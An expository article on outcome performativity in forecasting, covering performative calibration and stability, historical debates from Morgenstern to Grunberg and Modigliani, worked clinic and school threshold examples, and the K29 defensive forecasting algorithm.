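# Forecasts that change outcomes: outcome performativity and performatively calibrated predictions

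## How a forecast can change an outcome without changing the facts behind it

Outcome performativity means that a prediction can change an outcome without changing the recorded facts it was based on. In the standard example, American states and school districts try to raise low graduation rates with early-warning systems, which use records such as past test scores to estimate each student's chance of graduating. The district then directs money and staff time to the students with low estimates.

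*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) opens with this case because accuracy is an odd notion here. Suppose the system correctly flags a student as likely to drop out, the school steps in, and the student graduates. Anyone who later compares the warning with the record will count an error, even though the student would have dropped out without the warning. The district bought the system hoping for errors of exactly this kind. The warning changed the outcome without changing the student's old test scores.

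A forecast's effect on the outcome can instead make the forecast look better than it deserves. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) mention lenders and hospitals in *Actions Have Consequences*. A lender that charges a risky borrower a high interest rate makes default more likely. A hospital that moves a patient to palliative care, which eases the end of life without attempting a cure, may bring about the death it predicted. The school intends its forecasts to have an effect. The lender presumably does not, but when the borrower defaults, the forecast looks accurate in the records.

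### The setting, step by step

Kim and Perdomo describe a process with three steps. First, a person arrives with features x, meaning everything on record that the forecaster can use. People come from a population with a fixed probability distribution over x, which the forecaster cannot alter. Second, the forecaster assigns the person a prediction or decision d, which may depend on x. Third, the outcome y occurs. It is 1 if, for example, the student graduates or the patient survives, and 0 otherwise. The probability that y is 1 depends on both x and d and is written r(x, d). Kim and Perdomo call this response function "Nature", as do Gower-Winter and Krempl.

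The response function gives each person a set of probabilities, one for each possible decision. A student with poor attendance might have a 0.40 probability of the outcome without help and 0.80 with it, while a student with good attendance might have 0.90 and 0.92. The decision determines which probability applies, and the outcome then occurs with that probability. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and only one ever applies to any one student, since the school either helps or does not. Kim and Perdomo assume nothing about how complicated the function is.

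In their version, d comes from a finite list of decisions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) lets d be the forecast itself, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces and attaching one decision to each piece turns this version back into the finite one. School counsellors do much the same when they give extra attention to students whose forecast falls below a fixed threshold. The forecast then affects the student only through the counsellor's decision.

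In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the distinction between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which do, to a 1954 work by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the simplest response function with no features, so that it takes only a published forecast and returns the resulting outcome probability. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the probability that results from publishing it. Such a forecast is a fixed point of the response function, and a classical theorem guarantees that one exists whenever the function is continuous.

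Outcome performativity is a special case of performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and three co-authors introduced in 2020. In that framework, putting a model into use may change the whole distribution of the data, including the features. The framework covers many cases, but Kim and Perdomo point out that, without further assumptions, finding the best decision rule would mean searching through every candidate. Outcome performativity holds the features fixed, which makes the problem far more tractable but excludes some important cases.

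### What the setting leaves out

One case this setting excludes is strategic classification, in which people change their features, x, to get a better prediction from a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of students' success counts the number of books at home. Bank customers who rearrange their payment patterns to look creditworthy also change x. A single credit model can both lead to a high interest rate that affects default, which fits the setting, and prompt customers to rearrange their finances, which does not.

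The setting also requires what Kehrenberg and colleagues call locality, which means that a person's outcome may depend on their own forecast but not on anyone else's. In their counterexample, an accident partly blocks the main road as a concert lets out. A car navigation system predicts that a small cross-country road will be faster, so many drivers take it and it jams. Each driver's travel time now depends on the recommendations that all the other drivers received, so r(x, d) cannot be defined for one driver alone.

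Locality is a restrictive assumption even for schools, because a district has a finite budget and help for one student may mean less help for another. Kim and Perdomo ignore this, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note. How much it matters in a given district has to be measured.

A less obvious restriction is that the response function must stay the same over time, so the same features and the same decision give the same chance of graduating this year and next. If students began to see extra help as a stigma and stopped using it, the function would change, and anything learned about the old one would be out of date.

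### Ways of judging a forecast

Calibration is the basic standard for probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases with a forecast of 0.8, the outcome happens 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. If a forecaster gives each of 200 students a 0.8 chance of graduating and 160 of them graduate, the forecaster is calibrated at 0.8.

Multicalibration extends the same standard to chosen groups. Suppose half of those 200 students recently changed schools, and 65 of these movers graduate, compared with 95 of the other 100 students. The total is still 160, but the forecast of 0.8 was 0.15 too high for the movers and 0.15 too low for the rest. Perdomo writes the requirement as a collection of tests, each a function c that assigns a number to every combination of features x and forecast p. The forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p), where y is the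 outcome, is within a small tolerance of zero for every test. For the test that assigns 1 to movers and 0 to everyone else, the average over the 200 students is half of 0.65 − 0.80, or −0.075, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the forecaster fails.

The collection of tests determines how strict this condition is. If it contains only one test, which assigns 1 to everyone, then only the average forecast has to match the average outcome. If it contains every bounded test, the forecast has to equal the true outcome probability given the features. The performative version uses the same formula, but y is the outcome that occurs after the forecaster publishes p.

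A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision and an outcome are together. In ordinary machine learning, most losses measure error. When forecasts can change outcomes, losses can express quite different aims. Kim and Perdomo contrast the squared error, (forecast − outcome)², with the loss 1 − y, which ignores the forecast and depends only on whether the good outcome happened. The squared error is a forecasting loss and 1 − y is a steering loss. If a student with a forecast of 0.3 gets help and graduates, the forecasting loss is 0.49, which is poor, while the steering loss is 0, the lowest possible.

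A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Squared error, also called the Brier score, is one example. Someone who believes the chance is 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7, and 0.25 from reporting either 0.5 or 0.9. Absolute error is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. The same person expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

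All of this arithmetic assumes that the report does not affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the predicted event. Outcome performativity occurs when the forecast does influence the event.

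Performative risk is a predictor's expected loss on the outcomes that its own forecasts bring about. For example, a video site might display a clip more prominently when it forecasts a higher chance that a visitor will click, so that the actual chance of a click is 0.2 plus half the forecast. If the site forecasts 0.4, the chance of a click is 0.4, and the performative risk under squared error is 0.24. If it forecasts 0, the chance of a click is 0.2, and the performative risk is 0.20.

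A predictor is performatively stable if no other predictor has a lower loss on the outcomes it brings about. The forecast of 0.4 is stable because clicks then arrive at a rate of 0.4, and at that rate every other forecast has a larger expected squared error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers, because the data they generate never give a reason to replace them.

A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each predictor is judged on the outcomes it would cause. For the video site, the performative risk is 0.2 plus a tenth of the forecast, so the optimal forecast is 0. That forecast is false, since one visitor in five still clicks. It is also not stable, because on the outcomes it causes, its loss is 0.2, while a forecast of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.16. The site achieves its low risk by burying the clip, because rare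 clicks are easier to predict than common ones. Whether this is desirable depends on the loss one cares about.

Optimality is much harder to check than stability. A forecaster can certify stability using only the records that the current predictor has produced, but certifying optimality requires knowing what every rival predictor would have caused. In the same example, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.40 on records gathered under the forecast of 0.4, so nobody who looked only at those records would try it, even though its expected loss in use is 0.20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk. They call doing well on the data at hand learning, and moving the data to where a low loss is easier to achieve steering.

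### A clinic and a school

The two invented cases below are simple enough to work through by hand, and they recur in later sections. All patients look alike to the clinic's forecaster, and all students look alike to the school's, so the response depends only on the forecast, not on any features. Gower-Winter and Krempl make the same simplification in a model they call unrealistically simple and use as a building block for harder ones.

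The clinic publishes a forecast of each patient's chance of survival. Staff give care only if the forecast is at least 0.5, perhaps because the treatment is scarce and they reserve it for patients they expect to save. A patient's chance of survival is 0.7 with care and 0.1 without it.

Suppose a school publishes a forecast of each student's chance of graduating. Staff help a student only if the forecast is below 0.5, because they expect the others to manage without help. A student's probability of graduating is 0.8 with help and 0.4 without it.

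| | When staff act | Good outcome if they act | Good outcome if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | forecast of 0.5 or more | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| School | forecast below 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The graph of each response function shows the published forecast, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The clinic's graph is flat at 0.1 for forecasts below 0.5, then jumps to 0.7 at 0.5 and stays there. The school's graph drops at the same point, from a constant 0.8 to a constant 0.4.

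The forecast affects the outcome only through which side of the threshold it falls on. Patients with forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same care and have the same chance of a good outcome, but even a tiny change in the forecast alters both if it crosses the threshold. Care and help both do good. An optimistic forecast benefits the patient and a pessimistic one benefits the student only because staff give care to patients with high forecasts and help to students with low ones.

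The jumps occur under real threshold rules too, not just in small examples. Perdomo makes this point about school counsellors. It matters because most earlier results on finding stable predictors assumed that a small change in the forecast can change the outcomes only slightly. Boeken and colleagues use a similar jump in an epidemic example, where a forecast probability of many infections above 0.5 leads policy makers to order social distancing, and infections stay low.

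### Two uses of "performatively calibrated"

Researchers apply this phrase to two different objects, and it is easy to read one paper with the other's meaning in mind.

Perdomo applies calibration to a published forecast, which gives one number for each case. The forecast is performatively calibrated if its numbers match the outcomes that follow publication, and performatively multicalibrated if they also match under every test in a chosen collection. Suppose a school publishes a 0.6 chance of graduating for each of 100 students. If nobody then gets help and about 40 graduate rather than 60, the forecast is not performatively calibrated.

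Kim and Perdomo apply the term "performative calibration" to a response model, which is a learned approximation of the response function and so gives one probability for each possible decision. For the school, a response model is a pair of numbers, and the correct pair is 0.8 with help and 0.4 without. The model is fully calibrated if, within each group of people given the same pair, the probability for each decision is right, including decisions the staff would never take for that group.

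A response model can therefore contain errors that checking its published forecasts against outcomes will never reveal. Suppose a model gives each student a 0.8 chance of graduating with help and 0.6 without it, and the school abandons its threshold and helps everyone. The forecast that applies to each student is then 0.8, and if 80% of them graduate, the model passes every available check. Any error in the 0.6 stays hidden until the budget runs short and someone uses the model to decide whom to stop helping.

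According to Perdomo, making published forecasts match their own outcomes leads to one standard of success, performative stability, while a response model that passes suitable tests leads to the other, performative optimality. From here on, unless otherwise noted, "performatively calibrated" describes published forecasts, as it does in Perdomo's work.

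## The first view: a good forecast still comes true once published

Suppose a forecaster gives every student at a school a 0.6 chance of graduating, knowing from the response function that only 40% will graduate once the forecast is published. Parents who take the forecast at face value will be misled, and they could correct it only if they also knew the response function. Because of cases like this, the first view holds that a public forecast should match the outcomes that follow its publication, since people may have nothing else to go on.

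The view is also practical, because anyone with the published forecasts and the outcomes can compare them without guessing what would have happened if the forecast had not been published. Perdomo treats calibration as the essential requirement for a valid probability forecast, and the first view only requires that forecasts be calibrated to the outcomes that follow publication. The title of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* indicates that rewarding accuracy is not enough to make a forecaster publish a forecast that still comes true once published.

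### Morgenstern's denial

For a quarter of a century, it was in doubt whether such forecasts could exist. Business forecasting was fashionable in the 1920s. The "Harvard barometer", an index of business conditions dating from 1919, inspired new forecasting institutes in Europe, Australia and South America (Lenel, Köster and Fritsche 2020, *Futures Past*). The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, spent time at Harvard and came away thinking business forecasting was hopeless. He concluded in his 1928 thesis, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, that economic theory and statistics could not produce economic forecasts even in principle.

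Some of the reasons concerned data, such as samples that were too small and too varied, but the one people still discuss concerns publication. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes the philosopher Roger Buck's version, in which an economist predicts a wheat glut and a fall in price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch land to other uses, so the glut never comes. The economist might allow for this and announce a smaller glut, but farmers would react to that forecast too, and the economist would have to correct it again, apparently without end.

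Antholz (2006), in *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, reports that Morgenstern's verdict shaped German economics for decades, and dates the first journal article to check German forecasts against the actual figures to 1967. Antholz also recalls that in February 1928 a Berlin institute suggested that the German business cycle might be calmer over the next few years. The Depression began the following year. This embarrassed forecasters, but it is poor evidence for Morgenstern's argument about publication, because belief in the forecast is unlikely to have caused the slump.

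### The answer of 1954

Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied elections, where voters may join the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). All three asked whether a public forecast could still be right after everyone had reacted to it.

In an invented election, a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Voters like an underdog, so the candidate loses a fifth of a percentage point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. If p is the published share, the response function is r(p) = 0.56 − 0.2 × (p − 0.5). A pollster who publishes the private estimate of 56% will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 54.8%. The pollster would be right to publish 55%, because the reaction to that forecast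 lowers the candidate's share by exactly one point.

The general argument requires only that r is continuous and that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1. The gap r(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and at most zero at p = 1, because no outcome is above 1. The gap is also continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero at some forecast p, where r(p) = p.

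Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil exercise. A line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the square's diagonal. When several quantities depend on one another, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces the intermediate value theorem.

The argument holds even if the chain of corrections never settles. Suppose the underdog effect is stronger, so that each point the forecast is above 50% lowers the candidate's result by a point and a half, and each point below raises it by as much. A pollster who starts at 0.56 and keeps publishing the last result as the next forecast will get 0.47, 0.605, about 0.40 and then about 0.71, with the error growing each time. The self-consistent forecast, 0.524, still exists even though this procedure moves away from it.

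A forecast that stays correct once published may be hard to find, even if it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the first version of the election, if voters react only half as strongly because half of them distrust the pollster, the self-consistent forecast moves from 0.55 to about 0.555. This difference is small, but it would be larger if voters reacted more strongly. Palacio-Vera therefore thinks that a correct public forecast could exist without any forecaster ever discovering it. Perdomo addresses this problem with an algorithm that learns from published forecasts and their outcomes, with no prior knowledge of the response.

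Palacio-Vera's own model suggests that the difficulty of making a correct public forecast depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility.

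Economists soon found a reason to disregard the problem. John Muth proposed in 1961 that firms' expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, in a passage quoted in Hoover and Young's *Rational Expectations* (2013). Muth wrote that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would therefore have no substantial effect unless it drew on inside information. If firms already expect what the theory predicts, they learn nothing new from its publication. This argument doesn't apply to a school or a clinic, where staff commission forecasts because they don't already know the numbers.

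In a 1998 letter to a newspaper, the cosmologist John Barrow raised a mathematical objection, that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things such as choices. The objection is weaker for probability forecasts, because although a student either graduates or does not, the probability of graduating can be any number from 0 to 1. It still applies when the people reacting to the forecast choose between two actions, because a small change in the forecast can then switch their response from one action to the other.

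Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless predictions use only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating cases allow at least one correct public prediction. Harel concludes that in some cases self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible, which is compatible with Grunberg's claim about most cases.

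### Solving the clinic and the school

At the clinic, any forecast below 0.5 leads to no care and a survival rate of 0.1, so 0.1 is the only forecast in that range that comes true. Any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to care and a survival rate of 0.7, so 0.7 is the only forecast in that range that comes true. The clinic therefore has two self-consistent forecasts, even though its response function jumps at 0.5. Continuity guarantees a fixed point but isn't required for one.

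A forecaster who wants only to be honest has no reason to prefer one of the two forecasts over the other. The forecaster could even give 0.1 to half the patients at random and 0.7 to the other half, and both groups would survive at exactly the published rates. On the first view alone, all three policies are equally good, whether or not the forecasts help anyone.

A forecast coming true also doesn't show that the theory behind it is correct. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) imagines an economist whose worthless theory implies that a sound bank will collapse. The economist publishes the forecast, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. If publication was bound to cause the collapse, the bank would have collapsed whether the theory was true or false, so the collapse is not evidence either way.

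In another of Kopec's examples, the prediction only partly affects the outcome. Three voters flip coins to decide their votes, and an analyst predicts that candidate X will win because voter A will choose X. If the analyst keeps quiet, X is three times as likely to win if A votes for X as if A does not (3/4 against 1/4). If announcing the prediction makes voter B choose X, X is only twice as likely to win (1 against 1/2), so X's victory is weaker evidence for the analyst's hypothesis that A would choose X. Kopec also gives a case where the victory is evidence against the hypothesis.

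The school has no fixed point. When a student's forecast is below 0.5, the chance of graduating is 80%, so the forecast is more than 0.3 too low. When the forecast is 0.5 or more, the chance is 40%, so the forecast is at least 0.1 too high. The best single number to publish is 0.5, which is 0.1 too high.

Whether a jump can rule out a self-consistent forecast depends on its direction. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, as at the clinic, a self-consistent forecast always exists, however many jumps there are. Only a downward jump can take the response from above the diagonal to below it without meeting the diagonal. The school's jump is downward because a pessimistic forecast brings help, which is the purpose of an early-warning system.

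### Randomising the school's forecast

The school's forecaster can make the average forecast almost equal the graduation rate by publishing two numbers instead of one. Suppose 400 students look alike on paper. The forecaster picks 100 of them at random and gives them a forecast of 0.499, and gives the other 300 a forecast of 0.5. Staff help only the 100, of whom 80 graduate, while 120 of the other 300 graduate. The average outcome is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the average forecast is 0.49975. The forecaster can bring the average forecast as close to 0.5 as anyone likes by moving the lower number nearer to 0.5.

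Perdomo uses an even simpler response function to show why randomising is needed. The outcome probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5, and 0.01 below it for higher ones. No single forecast comes true, but an even mixture of 0.5 and a number slightly above it comes true on average. Perdomo therefore lets a predictor assign each person a probability distribution over forecasts and draw the published number from it.

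At the school, the draw amounts to a lottery for help. To a parent, 0.499 and 0.5 are the same forecast, but a student gets a counsellor with only one of them. The forecaster has taken over the decision about how many students the staff will help, and has set the share at a quarter to make the averages agree, not because the students' needs or the school's budget called for it.

### From one average to every test

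Matching the overall average is a weak requirement. At the clinic, a forecaster could give half the patients a survival probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.6. The first half get no care and survive at a rate of 0.1, and the second half get care and survive at a rate of 0.7. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.4, yet every forecast differs from its group's survival rate by 0.1.

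Performative multicalibration is Perdomo's remedy. With a randomised predictor, the published forecast p is itself a draw, so the average has to run over people, the forecasts they draw and the outcomes that follow. For a chosen collection of tests c and a tolerance ε, the predictor is performatively multicalibrated if

|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the collection,

where E stands for that average. Changing the predictor also changes the outcomes it has to match.

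Perdomo notes that when the constant function 1 is the only test, the condition reduces to the 1954 guarantee. Simon, and Grunberg and Modigliani, considered a single forecast of one aggregate quantity, such as a vote share, where the average is the only thing to check. With thousands of individual forecasts, there is much more to check.

Tests for particular groups protect small groups only weakly, because they average a group's error over the whole population. If the forecast is wrong by 0.5 for a group that makes up 1% of students, the average is 0.005, so the forecaster passes a test with a tolerance of 0.01.

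The condition is strictest when the collection contains every bounded test. One of these tests is +1 where the average outcome is above the forecast and −1 where it is below, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. For this test, the expression equals the average size of the error. A predictor therefore passes with zero tolerance only if every forecast is exactly right, except on combinations of features and forecast that never occur. At the clinic, 0.1 and 0.7 both pass every bounded test, and so does any random mixture of the two. The mixture of 0.2 and 0.6 fails if the collection includes a test that separates the low forecasts from the high ones.

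### Real outcomes and simulated ones

The same condition can be described in terms that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021 for predictions that have no effect on outcomes. For each published forecast p, we flip a coin that lands heads with probability p, which gives every person a simulated outcome alongside the real one. A judge is a function A(x, p, y) that takes the features x, the forecast p and one of the two outcomes y, and returns a number. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a chosen collection of judges if each judge's average is the same on real outcomes as on simulated ones.

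For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, this condition is equivalent to multicalibration. In this case, A(x, p, y) equals A(x, p, 0) + c(x, p) × y, where c(x, p) = A(x, p, 1) − A(x, p, 0). The first term is the same for real and simulated outcomes, so it cancels when we subtract the simulated average from the real one. The simulated outcome averages p, so the difference is E[c(x, p) × (y − p)], the expression in the definition of multicalibration. Conversely, any test c defines a judge that returns c(x, p) × y.

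The equivalence depends on the outcome being binary. If y were an exam mark between 0 and 1 and every student scored 0.5, a forecast of 0.5 would match the average perfectly, but a judge would easily tell those marks from coin flips, which can only be 0 or 1.

Perdomo finds this version revealing because the real outcomes depend on the forecasts, while the simulated outcomes are drawn directly from them. If a clinic publishes a survival forecast of 0.1 for every patient and one in ten survives, the records look the same as if the forecaster had predicted accurately without influencing anything. A judge who sees only the features, forecasts and outcomes can't tell that the forecast is why nobody received care.

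### The limit of randomising

The school's mixture of 0.499 and 0.5 passes the constant test almost perfectly. For other tests, the quarter of students with the lower forecast do about 0.3 better than predicted, and the remaining three quarters do 0.1 worse. Since 0.25 × 0.3 and 0.75 × 0.1 are both 0.075, the expression in the definition comes to about

0.075 × (c(0.499) − c(0.5)).

If c is continuous in the forecast, its values at two neighbouring points are close together, and the forecaster can make the result as small as required by narrowing the gap between the two numbers. Suppose no test in the collection changes by more than 10 per unit of the forecast. Then c(0.499) and c(0.5) differ by at most 0.01, and the result is at most about 0.001.

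A test that is 1 when the forecast is exactly 0.5 and 0 otherwise gives −0.075, however narrow the gap between the two forecasts. Sorting the students by their exact forecast reveals errors of 0.3 in one group and 0.1 in the other. A continuous test can also detect these errors if someone chooses it after seeing the two forecasts. For example, a test that climbs steeply from 0 at a forecast of 0.5 to 1 at 0.499 gives 0.075. If the forecaster narrowed the gap again, a steeper test would still detect the errors.

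Perdomo's introduction describes a predictor that passes all bounded tests, but the corresponding theorem covers only those that are continuous in the forecast. Its proof uses a gap small enough for the given test. For any finite list of continuous tests, some gap is small enough for all of them, but no fixed gap is small enough for every continuous test.

The school's staff apply one of the excluded tests every day when they check whether a forecast is below 0.5. A counsellor who compares the students who got help with those who did not will see that 80% of the first group graduated and 40% of the second, although their forecasts were practically identical. Randomising the forecasts cannot fix this, because every forecast below 0.5 is more than 0.3 too low and every other forecast is at least 0.1 too high. A test that equals +1 for forecasts below 0.5 and −1 for all others will therefore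 give at least 0.1 for any predictor the school could use.

The staff could fix this by doing the randomising themselves. Suppose the school assigns students to counsellors at random, and the counsellors' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55. A student with a forecast of 0.52 then has a 0.3 chance of meeting a counsellor whose threshold is above 0.52 and who therefore offers help, so the chance of graduating is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52. The response function no longer jumps, so the forecaster can publish 0.52 for everyone and pass every bounded test of features and forecasts.

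## How performatively calibrated forecasts are found from data

The forecaster who mixed 0.499 and 0.5 already knew the school's response function. A real forecaster has to learn from past outcomes, each of which depended on the forecast made before it. Perdomo deals with this by using online forecasting methods, which produce one forecast at a time from all the earlier outcomes. Some of these methods stay calibrated even if an adversary sees each forecast and then picks the outcome that is worst for the forecaster. Counsellors and voters also react to forecasts, but they are not trying to falsify them, so these methods stay calibrated with them too. The forecaster never has to work out the response function.

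### Calibration against an adversary

Finding performatively calibrated forecasts looked impossible for a while. In the 1980s, the statistician Philip Dawid described an adversary who makes it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. The school example is a milder version, with graduation rates of 0.8 and 0.4 where Dawid's example has chances of rain of 1 and 0.

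Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra got around this in 1998 by letting the forecaster randomise. The adversary knows the probability of each possible forecast but has to choose the weather before the forecast is drawn. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, derive this result and several later ones from one principle they call forecast hedging. The forecaster chooses today's forecast so that today's error tends to go in the opposite direction from past errors.

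One simple procedure restricts forecasts to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The forecaster finds two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low in the past and the upper too high, then picks one at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their past errors. On a grid of tenths, this keeps the average calibration error at 0.05 or less in the long run, whatever outcomes occur.

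At the school the guarantee fails because the staff react to the number drawn. The procedure would settle on forecasts of 0.4 and 0.5. The lower forecast is 0.4 too low and the upper one 0.1 too high, so a fifth of the students get the lower forecast and the rest get the upper one. The average error is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, more than three times the limit. A finer grid only lowers the average error towards 0.15.

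Foster and Hart say that a forecast "leaks" if it becomes known before the outcome. Their randomised methods rest on the minimax theorem for two-person games, and an adversary who sees the random draw can defeat them. Their deterministic methods rest on a fixed-point theorem and still work when forecasts leak, because anyone with the past record could already have worked out the next forecast. However, deterministic methods meet a weaker standard, since they can only pass tests that change continuously with the forecast. Foster and Hart think this matters little, because people close to the boundary between two actions hardly care which they take and may as well switch gradually. It does matter for the school's counsellors, who switch abruptly at 0.5.

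People can always see a public forecast before the outcome is settled, so Perdomo uses a deterministic method. It comes from *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018), which first appeared in 2005. Vovk and colleagues imagine a gambler who bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply, and who grows rich if the forecasts are bad. They prove that if the gambler has to announce beforehand how the next bet will depend on the forecast, and this dependence is continuous, the forecaster can always find a forecast on which the gambler gains nothing, whatever the outcome. They call this defensive forecasting because the forecaster only has to avoid losing.

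Vovk (2018) writes in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* that he learned the idea of continuous bets from Takemura in 2004, and he traces it to earlier work by Leonid Levin. He also notes briefly that the method works just as well when the outcome depends on the forecast. For public forecasts, this is the method's most important feature.

The resulting algorithm is called K29, apparently after Andrey Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. Vovk says the algorithm's main properties follow easily from that proof. The first derivation of K29 was informal, and *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* gave a rigorous one.

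### How K29 chooses a forecast

Suppose first that the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. Let E be the sum of y − p over all past cases. After the next case, the square of this total will be

(E + y − p)² = E² + 2E(y − p) + (y − p)².

The last term is at most 1. Only the middle term could let errors pile up, and the forecaster can always keep it from being positive. If E is zero or more, a forecast of 1 makes y − p zero or less. If E is negative, a forecast of 0 makes y − p zero or more. The square therefore grows by at most 1 per case, so after T cases the total error is at most √T and the average error is at most 1/√T. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes this as bookkeeping, because the forecaster corrects past mistakes and assumes nothing about the future.

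With several tests, each test c has its own running total of c(x, p) × (y − p) over past cases. One forecast can't always push every total towards zero, so K29 limits the sum of the squared totals. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two cases are. For a finite list of tests, the kernel multiplies each test's value in one case by its value in the other and adds up the products. When a person with features x arrives, the algorithm takes four steps.

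1. For any candidate forecast p, define S(p) as the sum of k((x, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) × (yᵢ − pᵢ) over all past cases i. A positive S(p) means that, in cases similar to this one, past forecasts were too low on balance.
2. If S(1) is zero or more, forecast 1.
3. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, forecast 0.
4. Otherwise, find a p between 0 and 1 where S(p) = 0, and forecast that.

Once the outcome is in, the sum of the squared totals has changed by

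2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)² × k((x, p), (x, p)).

In step 2, y − p is zero or less and S(p) is zero or more, so the first term can't be positive. In step 3, both signs are reversed, so the first term again can't be positive. In step 4, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If every test is continuous in the forecast, S must equal zero somewhere in between, and the first term is zero at that point.

A binary search finds the crossing. The forecaster evaluates S at the midpoint, keeps the upper half of the interval if S is positive there and the lower half if not, and repeats. Twenty halvings locate the crossing to within a millionth of the interval's original length.

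None of these steps depends on how y is generated. The first term is zero or less for both possible outcomes, so an adversary gains nothing by seeing the forecast before choosing y. Only the second term can increase the sum of squares. With |C| tests whose values lie between −1 and 1, it adds at most |C| per case, so no test's total can exceed √(T × |C|) after T cases.

### The school with a constant kernel

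If the constant 1 is the only test, the kernel always equals 1 and S(p) is E, the total error so far. E starts at 0, so the first student at the school gets a forecast of 1 and therefore no help. The student graduates with probability 0.4, leaving E at 0, or doesn't graduate, with probability 0.6, and E falls to −1. If E falls to −1, the next student gets a forecast of 0 and therefore gets help. That student graduates with probability 0.8, which returns E to 0.

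E therefore keeps moving between 0 and −1. If q is the share of students with a forecast of 1, the moves in the two directions balance when 0.6q = 0.8(1 − q), so q = 4/7. The average forecast is then 4/7, and so is the graduation rate, because 4/7 × 0.4 + 3/7 × 0.8 = 4/7. The forecaster passes the test almost perfectly, because the total error never exceeds 1 in size, even after a million students.

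Each forecast is still useless. Students who are forecast to be certain to graduate do so 40% of the time, and students who are forecast to have no chance graduate 80% of the time. As Perdomo and Recht point out, K29 with this kernel predicts that the last outcome will repeat, so a student gets a counsellor if the previous student failed to graduate.

Forecasts that get the average right can still lead to different graduation rates. The earlier mixture of 0.499 and 0.5 also got the average right, but 50% of students graduated instead of 57%, because a quarter of students got help instead of three sevenths.

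### A kernel that depends on the forecast

The forecasts become more sensible when the tests depend on p. Suppose there are two tests, p and 1 − p, so that high forecasts count more in the first and low forecasts count more in the second. The kernel for forecasts p and p′ is then pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′). If each student's outcome is the more likely one given the forecast, K29 starts as follows.

| Student | S(p) | Forecast | Help | Graduates |
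|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no |
| 2 | −p | 0 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 − 2p | 0.5 | no | no |
| 4 | 0.75 − 2p | 0.375 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1.14 − 2.16p | 0.53 | no | no |

The forecasts soon gather around 0.5 because of K29's guarantee. Half the difference between the two tests is p − 0.5, so K29 also keeps the total of (p − 0.5)(y − p) within about 0.71√T of zero. The school's forecasts are too low below 0.5 and too high above it, always by at least 0.1, so each forecast other than 0.5 lowers this total on average by at least a tenth of its distance from 0.5. The expected average distance is therefore at most about 7.1/√T, which is 0.07 after 10,000 students and 0.007 after a million.

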